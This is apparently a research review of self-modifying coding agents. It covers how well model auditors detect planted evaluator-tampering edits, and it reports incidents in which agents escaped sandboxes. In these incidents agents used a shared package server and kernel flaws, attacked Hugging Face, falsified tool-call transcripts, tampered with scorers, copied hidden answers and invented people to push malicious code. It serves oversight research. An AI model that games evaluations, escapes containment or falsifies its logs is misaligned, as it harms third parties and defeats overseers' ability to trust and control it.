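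Neither label depends on what the model intended or on whether the edit helped the agent, so an auditor only has to compare the code before and after. The rule is sensible because nobody can read intent from a diff, but it makes the category very wide. For example, a logging function that files results under the wrong generation number violates provenance, even if the misfiling makes later versions worse.

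The paper also describes tampering as a shortcut that raises measured performance without a real gain in ability. A change can be labeled tampering without fitting that description, so the paper's "tampering rate" is a rate of integrity faults. It would include both the DGM agent that removed its markers and an agent with a careless log format.

### Testing auditors on planted edits

Real changes don't come with verified labels, so Wang, Zhang and Shao planted edits in them. They took recorded changes from the DGM, Hyperagents and AFlow, a system that searches for better workflows of model calls. They had GPT-5.6 Sol write one to five pairs of edits for each change. In each pair, one edit violates a chosen obligation, while the other goes in the same place and appears to serve the same purpose but violates nothing. For example, if the violating edit saves 1.0 instead of the real accuracy,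 the benign one might round the real accuracy to three decimal places.

Sol wrote both halves of each pair, so an auditor can't score well just by recognising Sol's style. The researchers also identified at least a few real cases of tampering by hand, without relying on an automated auditor, and included them as examples in Sol's prompt.

The auditors did two tasks. In classification (1,765 samples), the auditor saw the whole change with one segment pointed out and judged whether that segment was tampering. In localization (1,801 samples), which is much closer to a real audit, the auditor had to find the tampering itself and list the line numbers.

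In the table, recall is the share of planted tampering edits the auditor found, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign partners it wrongly flagged. The cost covers all the localization samples.

| Auditor | Classification accuracy | Localization recall | False-positive rate | Localization cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0% | 24.8% | 0.2% | $14.70 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 53.7% | 48.2% | 35.2% | $3.60 |
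| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.0% | 58.7% | 7.4% | $68.60 |
| Grok 4.6 | 83.6% | 59.8% | 3.2% | $120.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.6% | 74.9% | 6.3% | $7.90 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.1% | 79.0% | 6.2% | $93.00 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 84.2% | 9.4% | $168.90 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244.00 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, fine-tuned | 53.5% | 83.4% | 81.2% | $3.50 |

Six of the models classified at least 80% of the segments correctly, but recall varied much more when they had to find the edits. The two best auditors missed about one in seven planted edits and flagged nearly one in ten benign counterparts.

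Fine-tuning helped the small Qwen model less than it might seem. Its F1 score on classification, which combines recall with the share of its flags that were correct, rose from 43.8% to 69.6%. But on a roughly balanced set like this one, an auditor that called every segment tampering would score about 67%. The 81.2% false-positive rate suggests that the model learned to do something close to that. (The tenth auditor, a simple text classifier, did worse than random guessing on F1.)

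Cost is hardly an obstacle to auditing with a model. Luna cost less than half a cent per localization sample and Sol about 14 cents. At those rates, auditing 80 changes, as in one DGM run, would cost roughly 35 cents with Luna or $11 with Sol, compared with the earlier estimate of $5,300 for a person to read the same number of diffs. If each change contained ten benign edits, Luna would raise about 50 false alarms over the run. A person could check those in a day or two, so Luna would be worth using as a filter for human reviewers.

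### The audit of released runs

Wang, Zhang and Shao chose Luna to audit the real changes because it was cheap and reasonably accurate. Besides the DGM, Hyperagents and AFlow, they included ADAS, in which a fixed agent designs new agents, and ScientistOne, an automated research system that edits its workspace but doesn't evolve its own harness.

| System | Iterations with a finding | Findings per iteration | Findings carried by the final best agent | Most common role |
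|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Unknown | Execution (42%) |
| Hyperagents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 | Evaluation (59%) |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 | Recording (30%) |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 | Execution (41%) |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 | Evaluation (38%) |

The audit covered only the main experiments, so it presumably left out the side experiment in which a DGM agent removed its markers. That experiment would have been a good test of whether Luna detects a hack that people have already confirmed.

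### How many findings could be false alarms?

Luna's false-positive rate of 6.3% applies to each benign edit, while the percentages above apply to whole iterations. An iteration with many benign edits gives Luna many chances to be wrong. If an iteration contains ten benign edits and no tampering, and Luna's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is

1 − (1 − 0.063)¹⁰ ≈ 48%.

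So Luna would flag nearly half of all iterations in a system with no tampering. With 15 benign edits, it would flag 62%, almost exactly the rate it reported for the DGM.

Luna also misses a quarter of the tampering, which pushes the other way. Suppose that a share p of iterations contains one tampering edit each, and that every iteration also has n benign edits. The share that Luna flags is then

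p × [1 − 0.251 × 0.937ⁿ] + (1 − p) × [1 − 0.937ⁿ].

Setting this equal to the reported rates and solving for p gives very different answers for different values of n.

| Benign edits per iteration | Clean iterations flagged anyway | Implied share with tampering, DGM | Implied share with tampering, Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 84% | 98% |
| 5 | 28% | 65% | 85% |
| 10 | 48% | 39% | 66% |
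| 15 | 62% | 3% | 40% |
| 20 | 73% | 0% | 4% |

The reported rates therefore can't be used to estimate how common tampering is, because they are consistent with tampering in most DGM iterations or in almost none.

The lower rows probably underestimate the auditor. The planted benign edits are in places where tampering would make sense, so they are harder to judge than a fix to a file viewer, for example. n is better read as the number of benign edits that touch scores, selection or records, which may be well below 15. However, agents' code is messier than the controls, so Luna may misread it more often. Luna's errors are also unlikely to be fully independent.

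The findings in the ADAS and Hyperagents runs are also spread a little oddly, closer to one per iteration than chance would produce. If 1.12 findings per iteration fell at random across the ADAS run, about 67% of iterations would have at least one, but Luna flagged 84.6%. For Hyperagents, the corresponding figures are 61% and 73.6%. Perhaps these agents repeat the same fault in most changes, or perhaps a model asked to look for tampering tends to report something. The DGM's findings don't follow this pattern.

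People could settle much of this by reading a random sample of the findings. Wang, Zhang and Shao inspected a sample of Luna's output by hand and describe the check in a supplement, but the main paper doesn't report what share of the findings they confirmed. A random sample of about 100 of the 774 findings would give that share to within ten percentage points, and would take one person about 17 hours at ten minutes per finding.

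Having Sol audit the changes too would make findings that both models reported more believable, though two models from one family probably share some mistakes. Judging from the numbers of findings, the released runs contain roughly 900 iterations, so Sol could have audited them all for about $120. Running Luna on human programmers' ordinary commits to similar agent code would also help. If Luna flagged half of those commits, the DGM's rate of 63% would look much less alarming.

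### How can Hyperagents tamper with a fixed evaluator?

In Hyperagents, about 250 of the 425 findings (59%) concern evaluation, but Zhang, Zhao and colleagues state that the agent cannot edit the official evaluator. These can both be true because Wang, Zhang and Shao define evaluation by what the code does, regardless of whose code it is.

The hyperagents write a lot of evaluation code for their own use. One function that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues reproduce searches a folder for result files, takes the last ten and reports a success rate to the meta agent. A comment in the code calls these the recent evaluations, but the Python search function doesn't guarantee any order, so the ten files may be old ones. An auditor could reasonably flag this as invalid measurement. The fault could mislead the agent about its own progress, but it wouldn't change the official score.

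Some of the tasks, such as reviewing papers and grading mathematics, are themselves a form of evaluation, so an edit to the agent's prompt can look like an edit to an evaluator. In the paper-review run, the meta agent noted that one version accepted 94% of papers and rewrote the prompt with thresholds aimed at accepting about 40%. In a grading run, it told the grader what share of solutions to expect at each mark, including about 35% at full marks and 6% at the mark just below. This might be sensible calibration, or it might be a way to agree with the human graders more often without judging the solutions any better, which would stop working on a set with a different mix of marks.

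The role labels are unreliable. In the localization test, Luna gave the right role for 40.2% of all the planted edits, including those it missed, and for about 54% of the edits it found. Many of the 250 findings may therefore belong under another role, and the differences between systems may partly reflect biases in how Luna assigns roles.

Some hyperagents may still have edited a copy of the official evaluator, since third-party documentation describes a container with write access to the whole repository. Researchers could check by sorting the findings by file. A flagged line in the folder that holds the benchmark's scoring code could be such an edit, unlike one in the agent's own performance tracker.

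### Findings that stay in the lineage

Wang, Zhang and Shao measured persistence by tracing the best agent's ancestors and counting the findings that were still active. Some findings from the first ten iterations of the DGM and Hyperagents runs were still active at the end, 80 to 100 iterations later. ADAS's released records don't contain enough information to link each agent to its parent.

This supports the worry that early faults can last for a whole run. But agents inherit harmless edits too, so false alarms would persist in the same way. It also doesn't mean that the best agents owe their scores to tampering. At their average rates, three iterations would be enough to produce the 3.5 findings in the DGM's best agents, and five or six would produce the 5.2 in those of Hyperagents.

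If tampering inflates scores, selection should favour flagged edits, and the lineages of the best agents should contain more of them than equally long lineages of ordinary agents. Researchers could make that comparison for the DGM and Hyperagents, since both archives record parents. A clear excess would be much stronger evidence of harmful tampering than the total number of flagged edits.

### Other tests of auditors

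Other tests from 2026 give less flattering results. Most use different models and tasks, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, January 2026) tested models as auditors on 517 records of coding sessions, 249 of them benign. A model wrote the sessions and software engineers checked them. The best auditor, GPT-5.2, had an F1 score of 45% when it read one session at a time and 63% when it compared several. The models also did better when more of the sessions in a group were benign. They had more trouble with hacks that depend on what the code means than with hacks visible in its form. The human reviewers didn't show this difference.

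Comparing edits could help auditors of archives like the DGM's, where one parent often has several children. If four children leave the scoring output alone and a fifth rewrites it, the fifth will stand out when an auditor reads their edits side by side. Wang, Zhang and Shao's auditors read one change at a time.

AI reviewers also miss many ordinary bugs. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a benchmark of defects in real code changes, reports that the best reviewers catch about a third of known defects. It recommends that developers use them to assist people instead of letting them approve changes alone. A team that judged Google's Gemini Code Assist by its comments would badly overestimate how well it protects them, because 78.0% of the comments were useful but it found only 8.1% of the known defects.

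Sometimes the reviewer notices a problem and approves the change anyway. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) tested reviewers on patches that looked plausible but were wrong. In 163 reviews, the model raised a specific concern about what the code did but still approved the patch, while in 106 it raised no concern. Developers should keep an auditor's comments as well as its verdict, because a later reader may take the concern more seriously.

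Human auditors don't necessarily do better than models. The LessWrong post *Research Sabotage in ML Codebases* describes a test on nine machine-learning codebases and sabotaged versions of them. The best model's first choice of fix was correct 42% of the time, and people assisted by language models did slightly worse.

An auditor may also flag a harmful instruction that has no effect. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) tested a monitor that reads prompts written by an automatic optimiser, and measured how often each prompt led to hacking. In two of three settings, the monitor flagged 4% and 5% of the prompts that rarely or never led to hacking. In the third it flagged 54% of them, mostly because the prompt told the model to hack but the model didn't reliably do so. Prompts are part of the harness, so some audit findings in self-modifying systems could be instructions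 like these. Running the agent with and without the edit might show whether an instruction has any effect, which an auditor can't determine from the text alone.

### What a diff leaves out

A diff audit can't find anything that doesn't appear in the diff, however good the auditor is.

Some tampering takes more than one edit, as when a later change connects an unused function to the scoring output. Wang, Zhang and Shao's auditors see one iteration's changes and the earlier versions of the changed files. If the function is in another file, the auditor sees only a harmless-looking line that calls it. In *CR-Bench* (2026), the earlier version of the code-review benchmark, reviewers also missed ordinary bugs that depended on code or conditions outside the diff. Damage can also build up from edits that are each acceptable, as it did in *HarnessX*.

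Other tampering happens only when the code runs. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to work out which records in a telecoms dataset referred to the same entity. It found the task's public repository, downloaded the hidden answers and converted them to the required format. The result passed all ten tests. Another agent built a real matching program for the same task and also got full marks. The final answer doesn't show how the agent produced it, and in a self-modifying system neither agent would have needed to change its harness.

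Zheng and colleagues compared two kinds of evidence on cases like this. Their tool records events on the host machine, such as which files reached the scorer and where the score came from. It reached a verdict in 126 of 144 runs, and 96% of those verdicts were correct. A language model given the task, the agent's transcript and the score, but not the host's records, was right 36% of the time. The researchers chose tasks where reading the task files wasn't enough to tell what the agent did, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary runs.

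Transcripts can be much more informative when they include the agent's reasoning. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 judge 3,632 successful hacks and 2,352 legitimate solutions. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the legitimate solutions, it caught 82% of the hacks when it could read everything, but 44% when it saw only the agent's commands and their results. The 82% may be too high, because the agents had been prompted to look for hacks and many would have discussed them openly. An auditor with only the diff has even less evidence, since it sees neither the reasoning nor the commands.

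An auditor can see changes to test files in a diff, but a copied solution looks like a correct patch, and copying may work better than tampering. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reviewed attempts by one of the team's models at programming tasks used for training. The model solved 60% of the tasks overall. It passed in 41% of the attempts where it tampered with the evaluation harness, 47% of those where it tampered with the tests, and 72% of those where it retrieved an existing solution. Part of this gap may be because the model resorts to tampering on harder tasks, and because the team had already hardened the environment.

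File-access logs can fill part of this gap. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) gave agents machine-learning tasks in which they could cheat by editing the evaluation script or by reading the test data during training. A hash of the script reveals edits to it, but only a log of the files that the program opened reveals whether it read the test data. When only one kind of cheating was blocked, a scripted attacker still succeeded in every run by the other method. The detectors raised no false alarms on benign runs, but the agent in those runs made no edits, so this is weak evidence of how often they would raise false alarms on an agent that constantly changes its own code.

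In the most extreme case, the agent changes no code, so there is no diff to audit. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave nine models 20 difficult tasks from Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM in an environment where they could read files but not change them. Gui had removed the later commits that contained the fixes, but nearly every model still went looking for the answer, mostly on the hardest tasks. The models typically made an honest attempt first. When that stalled, they searched the Git history, then Git's internal storage, and finally the rest of the file system for a newer copy of the source code or the hidden tests. Gui could detect these searches only because the harness had saved every command.

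## Would the reported measures stop or reveal an escape from the sandbox?

None of the papers on the DGM, Hyperagents, SICA and AlphaEvolve reports that an agent left its sandbox. This is only weak evidence that no agent did, because the records the developers describe would not show many kinds of escape.

Suppose a DGM agent, while solving a benchmark task, starts a script that sends an API key to a server on the internet. The agent hasn't edited its own code, so the archive of code changes looks normal. The harness's log may contain the command that started the script, but not the connection that the script opened a minute later. To see that connection, developers need a log from a proxy or firewall that the agent can't alter.

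| What the agent does | Archive of code changes | Harness's log of commands | Log kept outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends data to an outside server | Usually nothing | The command that started it | Destination, time and amount of data, from a proxy or firewall |
| Writes to a shared host folder | Usually nothing | The command, but not what a script did later | The changed file and the responsible process, from the host |
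| Calls the model from its own script | Usually nothing | The command that started the script | Calls missing from the harness's log, from a proxy or the provider's usage records |
| Takes over the host's kernel | Usually nothing | Commands leading up to it; later entries may be false | Unusual traffic, from a separate machine; the host's own logs may be false too |

The records described for the DGM, Hyperagents and SICA don't include network traffic or activity on the host. Ouroboros comes slightly closer to monitoring these, because its external supervisor watches the agent's processes. The developers may have had network logs, since many universities and cloud providers keep some, but no developer describes checking them for signs of an escape.

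### An early measurement from STOP

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) reports how often a language model switched off a sandbox while rewriting the program that directed it. STOP starts with an "improver", a short program that asks a model for better versions of some code and returns the version with the highest score. STOP then runs the improver on the improver's own code.

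The researchers added a sandbox to the scoring step, controlled by a setting in the improver's code. They had each of two models write 10,000 independent improvements to the starting program, then searched the text for code that turned the setting off or called Python's `exec` function, which can run code outside the sandbox. They repeated this with a comment that told the model not to change the setting, placed next to it in the code.

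| Sandbox bypasses per 10,000 improvements | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the comment | 42 (31 to 57) | 12 (7 to 21) |
| With the comment | 46 (35 to 61) | 17 (11 to 27) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. Both rates were slightly higher with the warning, but the differences could easily be due to chance. The GPT-4 results are compatible with the warning cutting the rate by up to about a third, but not with it nearly eliminating the problem. The models' comments typically justified the change as an efficiency measure, much like the innocent-sounding comment in the DGM's node 114.

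These numbers are now mostly of historical interest. The models are long obsolete, and the researchers searched the code without running it, so they may have counted harmless uses of `exec` and missed disguised bypasses. The model could also turn off this sandbox by changing one word in the code it was rewriting, whereas a Docker container gets its settings from outside. STOP therefore measured how often a model removed a safeguard it could easily edit, not whether it could break out of a container.

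A less precise observation from the same work may have held up better over time. The starting program also had limits on how many times it could call the model. When Zelikman and colleagues did not strictly enforce these limits, most of the first generated programs stayed within them anyway. But the programs that exceeded the limits scored better, so the improver favoured them. An outer loop could favour a sandbox bypass in the same way if code ran faster or could do more outside the sandbox.

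### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, much stronger models tested their sandboxes during evaluations of hacking skill. These were not self-modifying research systems, since no outer loop was evolving the agents' harnesses, but the agents ran in containers and virtual machines like those that developers of self-modifying systems use or recommend.

OpenAI's agents were attempting ExploitGym, a benchmark in which they had to produce working attacks on known software flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, each run had a separate container with no direct internet access. The agents could install software through Artifactory, a package server that OpenAI hosted, and many containers used the same login. Agents left messages for one another on the server and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet.

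OpenAI had several chances to notice:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | No effective response |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue |
| 5 July | The package server had crashed, and responders found that someone had gained administrator access | Rebuilt the server and blocked the known flaws; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
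| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of the package server's cloud identity | Stopped the evaluations and investigated |

On 8 July, a day after the evaluations resumed, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 worker processes on its production servers and copied credentials and four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

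The alert that led OpenAI to its own agents came 11 days after the second breakout and 54 days after agents first reached the internet through the package server. It came from separate activity, in which agents were breaking into OpenAI's research computers. Without that activity, OpenAI might have taken longer to learn that its models had attacked Hugging Face. It made the connection on 20 July, when it found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored elsewhere.

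The alerts worked better than the decisions that followed them. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. The break-in at Hugging Face began on a Saturday, and the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) also reports a change to its alerts, so that a serious one now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing before release.

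### What METR found in the transcripts

Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their investigation did not cover OpenAI's detection and response.

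The agents broke into another company's systems largely to learn how their score was calculated, so that they could get around a check they believed was in place. They had already worked out how to generate the "flags", the pieces of text that prove a task is complete. But they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained improperly, a check that OpenAI had not set up.

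Agents also targeted the evaluation. One replaced a trusted benchmark file on the package server with a version it controlled, although OpenAI found no evidence that any other run used it. OpenAI also reports that models sometimes tried to inject malicious code into the evaluator's container to hide that they had obtained a flag by cheating. A score can therefore become unreliable after an escape even if the scorer is outside the sandbox.

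About 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained falsified tool calls, which is the most important finding for logging. Some agents broke out of their containers and replaced part of the system that ran their commands, so the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST". Wijk and colleagues found only small test falsifications, but they acknowledge that they could have missed larger ones.

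OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This seems to conflict with the METR finding, but both statements may be true. A log can correctly record the command the model requested and the text that came back, even if the text is false because a different command ran. A complete log of tool calls, such as the one for Hyperagents, doesn't prove what the computer did. The steps that set up the falsification did appear in the transcripts, so a careful auditor could work out when a record stopped being reliable.

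It is unclear how far this carries over to self-modifying systems. The DGM's agents used much weaker models and fixed bugs in Python projects, which gave them less reason to look for security flaws. OpenAI also found that its agents' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the harness and instructions of its commercial products. In a self-modifying system, however, such instructions might be editable, and a later version could drop them.

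Impossible tasks also contributed. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. SWE-bench Verified should cause less of this problem because people have checked that its tasks are solvable. The package server is a closer parallel, since the tool instructions in Hyperagents also describe a package mirror. A mirror needs the same scrutiny as any other connection out of the sandbox.

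### The AI Security Institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident in the same month. AISI ran the agents in virtual machines that separated them from its other systems, but it had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the model developers' filters against hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

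In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. Another agent left public offers to collaborate and instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used.

AISI says this was not a sandbox escape. That is correct under the definition used here, because the agents stayed within the network limits AISI had set. An alarm for forbidden connections would not have gone off. General security monitoring detected the problem on 28 July, three days after the activity began, when data left through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour. If the agent had used only ordinary connections to GitHub, the monitoring might have missed it for longer.

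AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 1 October 2026) reports tighter control of internet access, monitoring of evaluations while they run, and a review of how AISI designs them. AISI then resumed most of its evaluations.

### Is a better sandbox enough?

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) assesses both sides of a dispute that these incidents intensified. One side sees the incidents as mostly fixable engineering failures, while the other doubts that any sandbox can contain a capable agent that does useful work.

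The details support the first view well. Green points out that OpenAI rebuilt its package server without fixing a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. On 19 July, agents used a public kernel flaw to get out of a container and take over the machine beneath it. A routine update could have prevented that escape. Other barriers held for a time. One agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet, but the network controls blocked it. It got out through the package server, which those controls allowed it to reach.

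In response, OpenAI now requires virtual machines for high-risk code, enforces network limits at two independent levels, and is adding tripwires. A tripwire could be a fake key that no legitimate task needs, so that any attempt to use it triggers an alert. OpenAI also has models monitor its agents' written reasoning, and says this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. The claim is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI made it after studying the incident, when it knew what to look for.

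There is also evidence that stronger isolation won't be enough. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a researcher who tested a model specialised in cybersecurity and concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain such an agent. Even an ordinary feature such as a display gives the agent more to attack. In September, two months after OpenAI began tightening its controls, one of its agents used the internet's address-lookup system to reach a chatbot on another machine. Green reports that OpenAI paused further training of the agent's model.

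Another objection applies even if no agent escapes its sandbox. Green, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog (2026), observes that agents in separate sandboxes left each other instructions in a shared package cache, and that the instructions changed what the recipients did. He compares this to a computer worm, which spreads by making each infected machine pass it on. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, similarly distinguishes what an agent can reach from what it is allowed to do there. A sandbox controls only what the agent can reach. In the AISI incident, for example, the agents had permission to reach GitHub but not to deceive its users.

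Self-modifying coding agents are easier to contain than most agents because their developers can install packages in advance, remove the package mirror and send model calls through a proxy. An office assistant that needs email can't work under such limits. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* separates the likelihood of a failure from the damage it could do, and explains that the possible damage grows as agents gain access. A research group can keep that damage small by giving its agents very little access.

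Versions can also pass information to each other through the archive, which a sandbox can't block without preventing self-modification. A strict sandbox could stop most attempts to reach the outside world, but developers would still have to inspect what each version passes on.

### What can 80 iterations without an escape show?

The DGM's main SWE-bench run had 80 iterations and no reported escape. Suppose that each iteration has the same probability p of an escape, that iterations are independent, and that the developers would notice every escape. The chance of seeing none is then (1 − p)⁸⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate compatible with a clean run at 95% confidence:

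p = 1 − 0.05^(1/80) ≈ 3.7%.

This is a loose limit. At a true rate of 3%, runs of this length would average 2.4 escapes, but about 9% of them would have none. GPT-4 bypassed STOP's sandbox at a rate of 0.42%, and at that rate 71% of such runs would have no escapes. Ruling out a rate that low would take about 710 iterations without an escape.

If developers would notice only a share d of escapes, the clean run limits p × d to 3.7%. The limit on p is then 3.7% / d, which is much looser when d is small.

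| Share of escapes that developers would notice | Highest escape rate compatible with 80 clean iterations |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 7.4% |
| 10% | 37% |
| Less than 3.7% | No limit |

In the last row, an escape could have happened in every iteration. Developers who keep only an archive of code changes may be in nearly the same position for escapes that leave the agent's code unchanged.

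Shared lineage weakens the calculation further. A child inherits nearly all of its parent's code, so ten versions from one branch reveal less than ten unrelated agents would. Statisticians make a rough correction for this by replacing the number of observations n with an effective number,

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the size of each related group and ρ measures how alike its members are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose the 80 iterations form eight branches of ten. With ρ = 0.5, they count as about 15 independent iterations, and the highest compatible rate rises from 3.7% to 19%. With ρ = 1, they count as eight, and it rises to 31%. The DGM's real family tree is less regular, and nobody has measured ρ for escapes.

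Counting the run's roughly 2,500 task attempts instead of its iterations would limit the rate to about 0.12% per attempt, but only if the attempts were independent. Each working version makes at least 60 attempts with the same harness, model and sandbox, so those attempts are even more alike than a parent version and its child.

The rate can also change during a run. A new tool might give every later version a way out that earlier versions lacked, and one escape can make the next easier. Some of the OpenAI agents that gained administrator access on 19 July did so with key material that earlier agents had left on the package server. Switching to a stronger model also changes the rate, so a lack of recorded escapes with Claude 3.5 Sonnet is weak evidence about a run with a model from late 2026.

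Developers can estimate how many escapes they would notice by staging some from inside the sandbox before a run, for example by sending a harmless file to an outside server or using a decoy key, and counting how many trigger an alert. If all 20 of 20 independent attempts did, developers could be 95% confident of noticing at least 86% of similar escapes. The upper limit on the escape rate per iteration, after 80 independent clean iterations, would then be about 4.3% instead of 3.7%. This test would not show how well developers detect escape methods they hadn't thought to try.

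## Do the safeguards suppress the behaviour that researchers want to observe?

A staged escape tests an alarm, but it can't show what an agent would do without the staging. Researchers who study misalignment want to know this, and a well-protected system gives them few chances to find out. Some therefore use a model organism of misalignment, a system built or used to exhibit a failure so that they can examine it. The name comes from biology, where researchers study fruit flies partly because they are easier to breed and observe than people.

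A self-modifying agent that tampered with its scorer inside a secure setup would make a good model organism. Researchers could find the edit that started the tampering, follow it through the archive, and check whether an auditor would have caught it. They have few confirmed cases to study. Wang, Zhang and Shao had a model write the tampering edits they used to test their auditors.

Developers of useful agents have good reasons to prevent tampering with the scorer. One inflated score can divert the rest of an expensive run. A developer who left the scorer open to study misalignment would probably get a worse coding agent and results that nobody trusted. Building a useful agent and studying misalignment are both legitimate aims, but a run designed for one is poor evidence for the other. In particular, the absence of tampering in a well-protected run is weak evidence that the agent wouldn't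 tamper if it could.

A safeguard can change what researchers see by removing the opportunity to misbehave, discouraging the agent from trying, signalling that someone is watching, or discarding the versions that misbehaved.

### Removing the opportunity

Zhang, Hu and colleagues keep the DGM's archive rules and parent selection fixed, and leave it to future work to make them editable. A DGM agent therefore couldn't tamper with selection by editing its own code, so the lack of such tampering in the published run doesn't show whether an agent would try it. Protecting a scorer likewise prevents researchers from seeing whether an agent would tamper with it. In Harmony Harness, an agent edited the scoring file as soon as Yu and colleagues removed the protections.

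Developers can recover some of the lost evidence by logging every blocked write. The log will record an agent that tries to change a read-only file, but not one that checks the permissions first and does not try.

*Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) draws on an older argument that controlling an open-ended search limits what it can find. The argument comes from a 2020 paper by Adrien Ecoffet, Jeff Clune (also a senior author of the DGM paper) and Joel Lehman. An open-ended search keeps producing new things instead of working towards one stated goal. Its lack of boundaries lets it reach solutions that nobody knew how to ask for, but also makes it hard to predict or steer. Sheth and colleagues add that developers have to keep revising their guidance, because a rule written for an early agent may not suit a later one with new abilities.

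A developer who protects the scorer probably gives up almost no useful inventions, because an agent doesn't need to edit its own scorer to get better at programming. Blocking the internet or banning specialised tools rules out many more inventions. Someone who studies misalignment loses a lot in both cases, because the unexpected behaviour they want to observe is the failures that these safeguards prevent.

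### Discouraging the attempt

In the diagnosis prompt, the DGM's developers ask for general improvements to the agent instead of fixes for particular tasks. They explain in public comments that Roesner and Kohno quote that they wanted to prevent over-specialisation, so they tell agents "to propose only general enhancements to their core capabilities".

Roesner and Kohno encountered this instruction when they tried to make the DGM misbehave, to find out whether a poisoned benchmark could lead an agent to write insecure code later, on ordinary tasks. In their main test, the agent had to write functions that fetch webpages over a secure connection. No recognised authority had signed the test servers' certificates, so code passed only if it skipped the certificate check. For the attack to work, the agent had to build itself a tool that supplied code that skipped this check.

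In the researchers' preliminary experiments, no tools of that kind appeared with the original prompt. They then changed the prompt to encourage tools that produce reusable snippets, and ran the search for 12 generations. An agent running on Qwen3.5-397B wrote a tool whose snippet always turned the check off, and used it when fetching pages from ordinary public sites. SICA and Hyperagents did not need such a change of prompt.

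This is a clear case of a safeguard hiding behaviour that researchers wanted to see, though that behaviour was over-specialisation, not tampering. The new prompt encouraged the tools, so we don't know what an agent with neutral instructions would have done. The original instruction also isn't fully reliable, since Yu and colleagues saw evolved DGM agents hard-code the types of bug in their search tasks, presumably under the same prompt.

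### Siren: routine tasks in weak sandboxes

Much better numbers on discouragement come from Anthropic, although they concern ordinary agents that don't modify themselves. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an evaluation that gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, with something outside it that would help the model finish.

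*Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 26 sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios, which are fixed so that every model faces the same test. The tasks are ordinary software development or operations work, and the bait is a credential, a file or a service that resembles the internet. Nobody tells the model that it may leave. Some prompts add pressure, such as a deadline or a warning about the cost of failure. Six Claude models took the test without the safeguards that Anthropic ships in its products.

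Siren separates three behaviours: reaching outside the sandbox or trying to, using what is found there, and using it in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allows, which Anthropic calls misaligned use. Claude Mythos 5.2 and the three Claude 5.5 models reached outside or tried to in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but their rate of misaligned use was only 0.6% to 1.6%, compared with 25.8% for the older Mythos 5 and 12.7% for Mythos 5.1. A developer who recorded only successful misuse would wrongly conclude that the newer models almost never cross the boundary.

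Small changes to the setup had large effects:

| Change | Effect on reaching outside |
|---|---|
| Remove deadlines and cost warnings | Changed by at most 6 percentage points |
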